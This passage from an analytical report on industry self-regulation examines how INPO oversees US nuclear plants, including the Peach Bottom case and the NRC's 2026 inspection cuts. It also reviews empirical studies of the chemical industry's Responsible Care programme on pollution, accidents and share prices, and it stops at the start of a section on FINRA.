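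On site, each evaluator covers particular objectives, observes the work and writes field notes that end in a finding and a recommendation. The notes also flag problems found in an earlier evaluation. The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. In at least one bad case, INPO's president sent the chief executive extracts from the notes before the team reported, with the worst passages marked in the margin. INPO also rates the plant overall from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and its president may discuss the rating with the chief executive in private.

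At INPO's annual conference for chief executives, its president has shown everyone each company's latest rating. A plant with a poor rating gets its next evaluation early, with shorter "progress check" visits in between. If managers still do not respond, INPO can take the matter directly to the company's board.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power. In 1984 it made one utility's cover conditional on receiving every INPO evaluation of that utility's reactors, and by 1991 INPO was routinely sending it evaluation reports. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear regulation, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, insurance is what Olson called a selective incentive, because a utility that tried to free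 ride would lose its cover. The threat of losing cover may matter more than the price, but neither Ellis nor Devanney says how much a poor rating adds to a premium.

INPO has something closer to public authority over training. A 1982 law on nuclear waste included instructions about training plant staff. The NRC responded by letting INPO develop the criteria and accredit each utility's programme, and it reviewed how INPO did so, according to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment*, a late-1980s chapter by a research panel. The NRC kept control of other matters, such as how many qualified operators each shift must have.

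### Peer pressure, and what happened at Peach Bottom

The fullest account of how INPO gets utilities to comply is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees drew on interviews with people in the industry and described a form of "communitarian regulation", in which utilities came to share beliefs about how a responsible company runs a reactor and put pressure on members that fell short. The title refers to the utilities' shared reputation. A chief executive whose plant gets a bad rating has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

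Interviews can show how this pressure works and why plant operators obey a private body with no legal powers. They are less reliable for judging how much safer the pressure made the plants, because people who have spent years on a reform tend to believe in it. Rees's study also ends in the early 1990s, before some of the industry's largest gains in output and some of its worst embarrassments.

The history of the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO did when a utility resisted. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described this history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC, and a freedom-of-information request later made it public.

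In December 1984, INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that the evaluation identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. INPO checked progress in April 1986, and Pate met Everett and Austin privately that month after an error with the control rods. In October 1986, another evaluation raised the plant's rating to 4.

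Five months later the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's evaluators had not discovered this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They told the company's managers first, and went to the NRC when that achieved nothing. The company's investigators then heard that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. One witness described a time when everybody in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

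In August 1987, INPO took its concerns to the board. Pate told a committee of directors that the company's recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. After an evaluation in September, INPO returned the plant's rating to 5. In October, INPO presented the results of a visit to head office, and Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate argued at length.

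In his January letter, Pate pointed out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently nobody at head office. He enclosed a copy for every director and asked the company to pass copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, though he accepted that senior management was responsible. He and Everett left the company that year.

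The Philadelphia Electric case is strong evidence that INPO was willing to confront a substantial member. The company ran two nuclear plants, and INPO told the directors that the company's leadership was at fault. INPO diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, and it objected to a recovery plan that it thought the government might accept.

But the case is weak evidence that private pressure is enough. Three years of warnings to the chief executive did not get the plant fixed, and INPO had raised the plant's rating months before the scandal broke. The NRC had noticed much the same problems, and its chairman had also met Everett privately in November 1986. The board forced no change in top management until the government had closed the plant. By then the plant was earning nothing, which gave the directors a strong reason to listen to anyone who could tell them what was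 wrong.

Peer pressure also failed to stop a later decline at Connecticut's nuclear plants. At a 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), Senator Joseph Lieberman recalled that the state's four plants had gone from among the best run in the industry to all being on the NRC's watch list. All four had been out of service. INPO evaluated these plants like any others, so it either missed the decline or could not reverse it. Its ratings of the plants would show which, but they are not public.

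### The operating record

The national figures are more favorable. Ellis's 2010 testimony compared the industry with its condition in the 1980s. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's most senior staff official, gives more recent figures. It covers the years since 2000, when the NRC introduced its current inspection system.

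| Measure | Starting point | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | About 63% in the 1980s | About 91% by 2010 | Ellis |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 in the 1980s | None at the average reactor by 2010 | Ellis |
| Routine radiation dose to workers | Level in the 1980s | About a sixth of that by 2010 | Ellis |
| Reactor shutdowns across the country | Average for the first five years from 2000 | About half as many a year since 2020 | King |
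| Events that brought a reactor closer to core damage | Level in 2000 | About 60% fewer a year | King |
| Inspection findings above the lowest level of concern | Average for 2000–2014 | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 | King |

Ellis was INPO's chief executive when he testified, but there is little reason to doubt the trend. King found that closures do not explain the later improvements, because the results are essentially the same per reactor. Shutdowns rose slightly up to 2024. The drop in inspection findings is the least reliable of these measures, since the NRC changed some of the thresholds for security findings during the period.

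The capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces, mainly measures reliability. Reliability and safety overlap, because a plant with well-maintained equipment has fewer breakdowns of every kind. But a reactor can produce plenty of electricity while a hidden defect gets worse, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio before 2002.

Meltdowns are too rare for the absence of one to prove much. Roughly a hundred reactors running for 47 years comes to about 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,500 chance of melting down in any year, the probability of no meltdown in that time would be (1 − 1/1,500)^4,500, or about 5 per cent. At that rate, a country with 94 reactors should expect a meltdown about every 16 years. The clean record therefore makes a much higher risk implausible, but it can't show that the risk is acceptably low. Events that brought a reactor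 closer to core damage are more informative because there are enough of them to count.

### Did INPO cause the improvement?

Because every utility belongs to INPO, researchers looking for its effect can only compare the industry before and after it began. Several other changes in the same years could also have made plants safer or more productive.

Government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. The NRC imposed new requirements on equipment, procedures and staffing, and it has since changed its inspection system more than once. The improvements that King reports began when INPO was already 20 years old, so INPO's creation is a poor explanation for them. INPO may have helped sustain them, but so may the NRC inspectors stationed at every plant.

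Utilities also had a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of accidents. If the harm to the public exceeds the insurance on the plant responsible, every reactor owner must contribute, up to a fixed sum per reactor. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it led utilities to found INPO. This is hard to believe, because the limit in 1979 was $5 million per reactor, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost its owner and others about $1 billion. Fear of a similar accident, or of a hostile Congress, must have been a much stronger motive.

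Price-Anderson is more plausible as a cause of later improvement. Congress raised the limit to $63 million per reactor in 1988, so a company with ten reactors could owe $630 million for an accident at another company's plant. Even then, as the National Academies panel observed, a catastrophe would cost the public more than the utility could be made to pay, so liability alone was too weak an incentive.

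Experience must also have helped, since many American reactors were new or unfinished in 1980 and their operators had a lot to learn. Devanney attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with an overbuilt electricity system, though this would not explain fewer shutdowns or lower radiation doses.

The timing of the improvement doesn't show whether INPO caused it. According to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, the average capacity factor was 56 per cent in 1980, 58 per cent in 1985, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. It hardly rose during INPO's first five years and rose fastest in the 1990s. INPO could still be responsible, since retraining staff and replacing managers takes time, but a slow effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

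Researchers have been able to properly test only one rival explanation, deregulation. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies whose income depended on the electricity they sold. A few of these companies came to own many plants. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under traditional regulation. They found that deregulation and consolidation raised operating performance by about 10 per cent, mostly because reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods.

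Both groups of reactors in that comparison belonged to INPO, so membership cannot explain the difference between them. But deregulation accounts for only a small part of the long-run improvement. A 10 per cent increase at half the reactors would raise national output by about 5 per cent, whereas the rise in capacity factor from 63 to 91 per cent is an increase of 44 per cent. INPO, the NRC, experience and the other causes together account for most of that rise.

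*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a similar comparison and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and that some measures of it improved. Some policymakers had worried that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. A possible explanation for the finding is that an unplanned shutdown is expensive for a company that sells electricity in a competitive market. If so, plant owners have a financial reason to avoid many kinds of failure, and INPO has an easier job than an inspector whose advice costs companies money without saving them any.

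INPO probably did contribute, but how much is unknown. NRC staff who ran a similar inspection programme in the early 1980s told GAO that INPO's evaluations were effective and more comprehensive than their own, and Peach Bottom shows that INPO could recognise bad management. If INPO released its old ratings, researchers could investigate the size of its contribution by comparing plants that narrowly missed a good rating with plants that narrowly got one. If peer pressure works, those that narrowly missed should have improved faster.

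### How far the NRC relied on INPO

In 1990 two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO whether the NRC was treating INPO's work as a substitute for its own. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of inspections at the time. NRC inspectors had to read the evaluations but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. This policy dated from August 1990, when the NRC tightened its rules after a congressional subcommittee complained that it had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports.

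The auditors did find that the NRC had in the past cut back its inspections of plant management because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. The NRC team responsible visited three plants in the 1979 fiscal year, five in 1980 and ten in 1981, but in 1982 the NRC reduced this to between three and six a year. These visits were separate from the roughly 6,000 safety and compliance inspections that the agency conducted each year. They were also one of its ways of judging how well INPO was doing, so the reduction meant that the NRC relied more on INPO while checking it less.

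The NRC had also stopped issuing some of its warnings. When it learns of a fault that could affect several plants, it can send them all a public information notice. It issued about 90 a year, but in about 12 cases over two years it decided against a notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. One case involved incorrectly set relief valves at three plants, which could have disabled a safety system. INPO warned the utilities, so there was no obvious loss of safety, but its warning was confidential and the public never saw it. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had written about the same problem. According to GAO's web page for *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), which tracks the recommendation, the NRC did so.

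In the first half of the 1990s, INPO took its members' side against their regulator, accusing the NRC's regional staff of intruding on the work of plant managers. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. INPO's leaders insist that it is not a lobby, and Ellis said in 2010 that it "cannot act as an advocate for the nuclear power industry". INPO may have been right that the inspectors were making plants harder to run safely, but its intervention is difficult to distinguish from advocacy.

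### Candour and secrecy

INPO's officials told GAO that evaluations were confidential partly because staff would be less open with evaluators if their words might appear in a newspaper. They also said that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim to meet the legal requirements, when INPO wants it to exceed them. Publication, they said, would also turn INPO into something like a regulator, and utilities might then cooperate less. An anonymous comment on Devanney's blog, apparently from a former plant worker, lends this a little support. The writer disliked INPO's inspections at least as much as the NRC's, but recalled that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" and would fight the NRC when they thought it justified.

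The Critical Mass Energy Project, a watchdog group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, used the Freedom of Information Act to request INPO's reports on operating events from the NRC, which had received copies from INPO. The NRC refused, and the group sued. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily if the company would not normally release it to the public. INPO's reports met this test, so the NRC could keep them secret.

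The following year the group obtained confidential INPO evaluations anyway and compared them with the NRC's public reports. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group said the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found. In operator training and qualification, INPO had listed 35 problems nationwide and the NRC had addressed 13. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's inspections went beyond the safety issues the agency regulates, so its list would naturally be longer. The group would not reveal its source, and the newspaper could not confirm that the documents were genuine. If they were, they reflect rather well on INPO, which had looked harder than the government, but they also suggest that the public was missing a good deal of information about local plants.

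It is unclear how much INPO's secrecy encourages candour. Philadelphia Electric had complete confidentiality for years and was defensive throughout. Utilities must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, but the public does not see INPO's analysis or ratings and would need them to judge whether INPO is a demanding inspector or a lenient one.

In Van Koten's model of self-regulation, a private body behaves well only if the government can see how much effort it makes. This suggests that secrecy from the public may matter less than secrecy from the regulator. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluations, so the agency has some idea of what INPO is doing. But the public has to trust the agency to notice and act if INPO's standards slip.

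### A smaller public backstop in 2026

The NRC is now reducing its own inspections. In March 2026 it approved revisions to its inspection system that the law firm Morgan Lewis calls the most substantial since 2000 (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The revisions cut routine inspection at a typical site by 38 per cent, from about 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes the change to better industry performance, advances in technology, a 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors.

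NRC staff proposed abolishing the team inspection that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two fewer inspectors, a narrower scope and visits only every three years, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the official record of the decision. A major engineering inspection will also take place every three years instead of annually.

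None of this formally transfers work to INPO. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell wrote that INPO's assessments should complement the NRC's oversight, not replace it. Crowell voted for most of the changes but recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had become so focused on licensing new plants that it paid too little attention to existing ones. The agency again expects many applications for new reactors and has recently lost staff at a historically high rate. In September 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs. That month, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress questioned whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effect of its changes on safety.

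In practice, the industry will do more of the checking. When plant owners proposed in 2017 to replace the NRC's engineering inspections with their own assessments, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017) that employees choose what to examine knowing where the awkward problems are. Employees may also be used to conditions that would alarm an outsider. At Indian Point, in New York, a leak grew from an eighth of a gallon to eight gallons a minute, and staff dismissed the increase as "insignificant". INPO's teams reduce this problem by including people from other companies, but those people have spent their careers in the same industry and may be used to the same conditions.

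The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of its changes by December 2028 and then review its agreement with INPO. The years until then will be a test of whether INPO is strict mainly to avoid NRC intervention, in which case its standards should eventually fall, or because its members fear another accident. Outsiders still cannot see INPO's ratings, so they will have to judge from shutdowns and other reported events.

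## What comparisons of chemical plants show about Responsible Care

Outsiders can test the programme much better than they can test INPO, because many chemical companies never joined Responsible Care. Since 1987, American plants have also had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. Researchers have used these figures, accident records and share prices to compare members with non-members. They found no sign that the early programme reduced pollution, but some evidence that it prevented accidents and protected share prices across the industry, including those of non-members.

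### A promise with little checking

Members of the American association accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified what companies should organise but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. It ranked producing less waste above recycling it, and recycling above treatment. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or phasing out a solvent, but also by using less office paper.

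Companies also assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's publications told members to "move at the pace that's right for them". The association relied mostly on embarrassment. It held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could identify lagging ones and press them to improve. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Harsher penalties carried a legal risk, because American competition law limits how far companies can jointly punish a competitor.

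A programme like this invites adverse selection, with heavy polluters joining for the sake of their image. It also invites moral hazard, where people take less care because something protects them from the consequences. Membership offered some protection because, after an accident, a company could argue in court that it had followed accepted industry practice and so had not been negligent. The Canadian companies' lawyers had worried instead that a court would hold the code against them.

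Other scholars, including Rees, thought that shame, shared values and the exchange of know-how could change companies' behaviour without formal penalties. If so, members should have improved faster than other companies, and the effect should have been strongest on the worst polluters, who had the most to learn and to be embarrassed about.

### Who joined

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants.

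The release figures are misleading because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. King and Lenox therefore divided the weight of each release by the smallest spill of that chemical that companies must report to the government as an emergency. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11.

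They then estimated the score that a plant with a given number of employees would normally have in each narrow branch of the industry and each year. A plant's "relative emissions" are the difference between its actual score and this estimate. A company's relative emissions are the average for its plants, weighted by size. A large plant making a dirty product therefore counts as a poor performer only if it pollutes more than similar plants do.

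Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. This fits Olson's theory, since these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry and to pollute more than other companies in the same branch. The table, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates, shows how much some of these characteristics mattered for a company that starts with the average chance of belonging. Each change in a characteristic is one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ.

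| Company in 1990 | Chance of belonging to Responsible Care |
|---|---|
| Average chance | 9% |
| Pollutes more than similar companies | 12% |
| Works in a dirtier branch of the industry | 20% |
| Has more employees | 19% |

Poor performers were therefore over-represented among members, but a company's size and line of business mattered much more. The 1990 figures also can't show that dirty companies joined because of the programme, because most members that year had joined the trade association before it adopted Responsible Care, for its lobbying and other services.

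The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test because they knew what they were signing up to. They too polluted more than similar non-members, although the difference was smaller. That supports adverse selection, but as far as King and Lenox could tell, the membership was not getting dirtier over time, and companies that left were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox also mention that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

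### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox next looked at how much each company's relative emissions changed from year to year, allowing for its size, its line of business and how much it polluted to begin with. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies is 0.8, but it was unlikely to be due to chance.

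King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that removes any lasting differences between companies. It measures whether companies' performance changed when they joined or left the programme during the period. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this test could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox concluded that the evidence of harm was weak, but they were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

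They also compared the years before and after the programme began in 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. One possible reason is that activists and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, Responsible Care did more to clean up non-members than members. But the "before" period covers only 1987 to 1989, which is a short baseline for figures that change sharply whenever a plant installs new equipment or has a spill.

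Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade, and members' emissions fell too. Press coverage sometimes blurred the difference between improving more slowly and polluting more, and left out the uncertainty in the findings. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that members had improved "significantly slower" than the industry as a whole, which is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

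### Correcting for the kind of company that joins

A simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if companies joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution, and better if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They also distrusted some of King and Lenox's data on changes in output, because plants reported the changes inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

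Their solution was to look for "instruments", things that affect whether a company joins but have no other effect on the plant being studied. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant too, although nothing else about that plant has changed. Researchers can use cases like this to estimate how membership itself affects pollution. The method assumes that Dow's engineers do not use what they learn in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant.

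This approach cannot work for companies with only one plant, so for those Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. These instruments are easier to doubt, because a company that was already funding the association's lobbying in 1988 may have differed from its rivals in ways that affected its pollution for years afterwards.

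The working paper's main measure is the weight of a plant's air pollution per employee, adjusted for toxicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant effect of membership on this measure, but in the 2013 journal version they reported a large increase.

| | Working paper | Published version, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and plants, 1988–2001 | 1,523 and 2,735 | 1,759 and 3,278 |
| Effect of membership on pollution per employee | About +5%, not statistically significant | +15.1% |
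| Effect of membership on total pollution | No evidence of a reduction | +15.9% |
| Average yearly decline at all plants | 6% (air pollution per employee) | 4% (total pollution) |

An increase of 15.9 per cent means that a member's plant polluted that much more than an equivalent plant whose owner had not joined, not that members' pollution rose from one year to the next. At the average rate of decline, the member's plant would be between three and four years behind the other plant.

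The larger sample may explain some of the difference between the versions, and the choice of instruments may explain more, since the working paper relied partly on whether a company had been a member the year before and the published version did not. The estimates are also sensitive to other choices of method. The working paper's main model controls for each plant's pollution the previous year. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger replaced this with a control for each plant's permanent characteristics, the estimated increase rose from 5 to 11 per cent, though it was still not significant. The figure of 15.9 per cent therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that membership did not reduce pollution. Even in the working paper, plausible effects ranged only from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase.

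The working paper also contains the best evidence of adverse selection. Before any correction for which companies joined, members' plants polluted roughly a quarter more per employee than other plants with similar characteristics. The correction reduced this gap to about 5 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of company that joined rather than from membership itself.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked whether averages hid a useful effect on some plants. They found signs that the dirtiest plants benefited, perhaps because they had most to learn from other members, while cleaner plants got worse. But the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 per cent of member plants. They also estimated that if the 884 non-member plants in 1999 had joined, pollution per employee would have risen significantly at 377 and fallen significantly at 17.

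Nobody has established why membership would make a plant dirtier. Regulators may have paid less attention to members, or companies may have treated joining as a substitute for spending on cleaner equipment. Both would be forms of moral hazard. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about other voluntary schemes, which some authors find quite effective at reducing pollution and others find useless or counterproductive.

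### Why accidents may be different

Responsible Care also aimed to prevent accidents like the one at Bhopal. In a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

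Member plants had more of these accidents than other plants. To estimate how many they would have had outside the programme, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that affected whether a company joined but not its risk of an accident. They used the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law was already forcing companies to cut these pollutants, so joining a programme to reduce pollution added little to the costs of companies with a high share.

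| Serious accidents per 100 plants a year | |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated by the model | 1.32 |
| Members if they had not joined, estimated by the model | 4.31 |

By this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also found that the same hidden characteristics made companies more likely to join and more likely to have accidents. This is another case of adverse selection, and it would explain how members could have more accidents than non-members even though the programme was reducing accidents.

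The direction of this result is more believable than its size. It implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members, which is a very big difference even though members' plants were larger and handled more dangerous materials. The model also estimates that members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year involving process safety or breaches of rules related to the codes, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. These figures cannot both be right, because the first group is a subset of the second. The estimates must be very imprecise, and they are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

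The instrument is also open to question. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies cut hazardous air pollutants by burning or absorbing them before they leave the plant, which has little to do with the guard rails and pressure controls that prevent accidents. That is reasonable, but a company that must rebuild part of a plant to satisfy the EPA may also make it safer, in which case the programme would get credit for an effect of the law.

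In the version published in 2013, the economists also compared member plants with non-member plants of similar size and other recorded characteristics. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30 per cent of the rate members would otherwise have had. This method cannot adjust for unrecorded differences between plants, but it does not depend on the instrument, and its result is easier to believe. With 1,037 member plants and average property damage of $26 million per accident, a reduction of this size would save about $180 million a year, while the larger estimate would imply savings of about $800 million.

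Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme could do one without the other because preventing accidents and reducing pollution cost companies different amounts and bring them different rewards. An accident destroys equipment, raises insurance premiums and leads to lawsuits, so a company gains by preventing one. Many of the toxic chemicals that plants had to report were otherwise unregulated, and releasing less of them brought in no money. Safety can also improve a good deal when senior managers pay attention to it, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating. The programme got managers' attention by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution, by contrast, usually requires buying new equipment.

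This fits the theory that firms want only as much oversight as is profitable for them. A chemical company bears much of the cost of its explosions but very little of the cost of its routine emissions. Nuclear companies likewise bear the cost of their unplanned shutdowns. A self-regulatory body may do reasonably well at preventing harms to its members but badly at preventing harms to everyone else.

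### What the large companies got for their money

The companies that pushed for Responsible Care wanted to stop other firms' accidents from damaging them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether the program achieved this. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept the 92 that had killed or injured somebody, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all, moved over the next five days, adjusting for movements in the overall stock market.

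The company responsible for a typical accident lost about 1.4 per cent of its market value, and a further 2.6 per cent if an employee died. Other companies with plants in the same branch of the industry also lost value, and the amount changed over time.

| Period | Loss to other companies in the same branch after an average accident | Loss to a company worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% | $30 million |
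| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% | $110 million |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible | Negligible |

Barnett and King's study is the clearest measurement of shared reputation in the chemical industry, and it appears to show Responsible Care working as its founders wanted. They also found that the benefit depended on which company had the accident. After 1990, an accident at a member company did less damage to the rest of the industry than the earlier pattern would predict. But when an accident happened, members' shares were no better protected than non-members' shares.

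Barnett and King think that communication explains this. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and large companies helped small ones respond to emergencies. People who already know what a plant does and how it prepares for accidents may learn fewer alarming things when one happens. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this is a plausible interpretation rather than a finding. If the programme also made plants safer, investors may have had good reason to treat an accident at a member company as bad luck.

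The timing is weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests. Barnett and King analysed more than 30,000 company-accident pairs, but these came from only 92 accidents. Judging by the averages they report, about four happened before Bhopal and about 16 between Bhopal and the start of the programme, so a few unusual cases could have affected the comparison a good deal. They found no sign that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal. But the EPA began collecting figures on toxic releases in the same years, which may have changed how investors judged chemical companies regardless of what the association did. A five-day window also can't show whether prices later recovered.

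If non-members got the same protection for free, companies had a reason to leave. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of industry data to compare two explanations of why they stayed. Members might get benefits that non-members could not, or be willing to pay for an institution that benefited everyone. Lenox found evidence for the second explanation, which is what Olson's theory predicts for companies with a large enough stake. In the earlier paper on self-regulation, Lenox had argued that the free riders were mostly small companies or companies that made few chemicals, whose absence the public would hardly notice.

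So the largest companies probably got what they paid for, even though members' pollution fell no faster than nonmembers'. King and Lenox had already observed that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of the industry, without solving the underlying problem. A fishing community that manages its own fishery cannot protect its members this way, because they go hungry if the fish disappear. When a self-regulatory body protects an industry's reputation, its members' satisfaction is poor evidence that the public is getting what it needs.

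### The move to outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation needs penalties and that informed outsiders should help apply them. They thought INPO might have succeeded because the NRC backed it. By the late 1990s, some chemical industry leaders were also publicly admitting that Responsible Care's results had been disappointing and that gentle pressure might not be enough.

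The association then changed the programme. Barnett and King report that new leaders took over, partly because of published research suggesting that members had not cut their pollution, and reportedly disciplined some companies. Andrew King, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says his work with Lenox played a direct role in the reform, and cites a federal government report. King has an interest in that claim, but Barnett and King's account of the same events makes it plausible. The critics could make their case because the EPA's figures were public, unlike INPO's ratings in nuclear power, which are secret.

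The most important change required independent auditors to certify members' management systems. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date this requirement to 2002, while studies of certification treat it as mandatory from 2005, probably because the association gave companies time to comply. Certification addresses the complaint that companies assessed themselves, but the codes still set no limits on pollution. A company can have an excellent system for setting goals and recording progress and still choose easy goals. Companies also usually pay their own auditors, and randomised experiments in other industries suggest that this affects what auditors report.

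*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found that mandatory certification had no statistically significant effect on members' plant accidents on average. The study used data on 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in accidents at members' plants after certification became mandatory with the change at other plants over the same period. This removes any steady difference between the two groups, as well as anything that affected the whole industry equally.

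Accidents are rare, so certification could have had a moderate benefit that the study missed. The original programme may also have already achieved the easiest safety improvements by getting chief executives to pay attention, leaving auditors with less to add. Pollution would be a harder test of the reform, because the unchecked programme failed there. King and Lenox's figures end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so their results are evidence against self-regulation without outside checks, but cannot show how well Responsible Care has worked since it introduced those checks.

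## What disciplinary and employment records show about FINRA

FINRA publishes much more about its members than INPO or the ACC does. Anybody can look up a broker's past employers, customer complaints and punishments in BrokerCheck, FINRA's free online database, and economists have used it to follow more than a million careers. They found that misconduct is concentrated in a minority of advisers and firms, that most offenders keep working in the industry, and that arbitrators erased thousands of complaints that would have helped predict further misconduct. But because the law requires nearly every broker to belong to FINRA, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for chemical companies.

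### From an examination to a penalty

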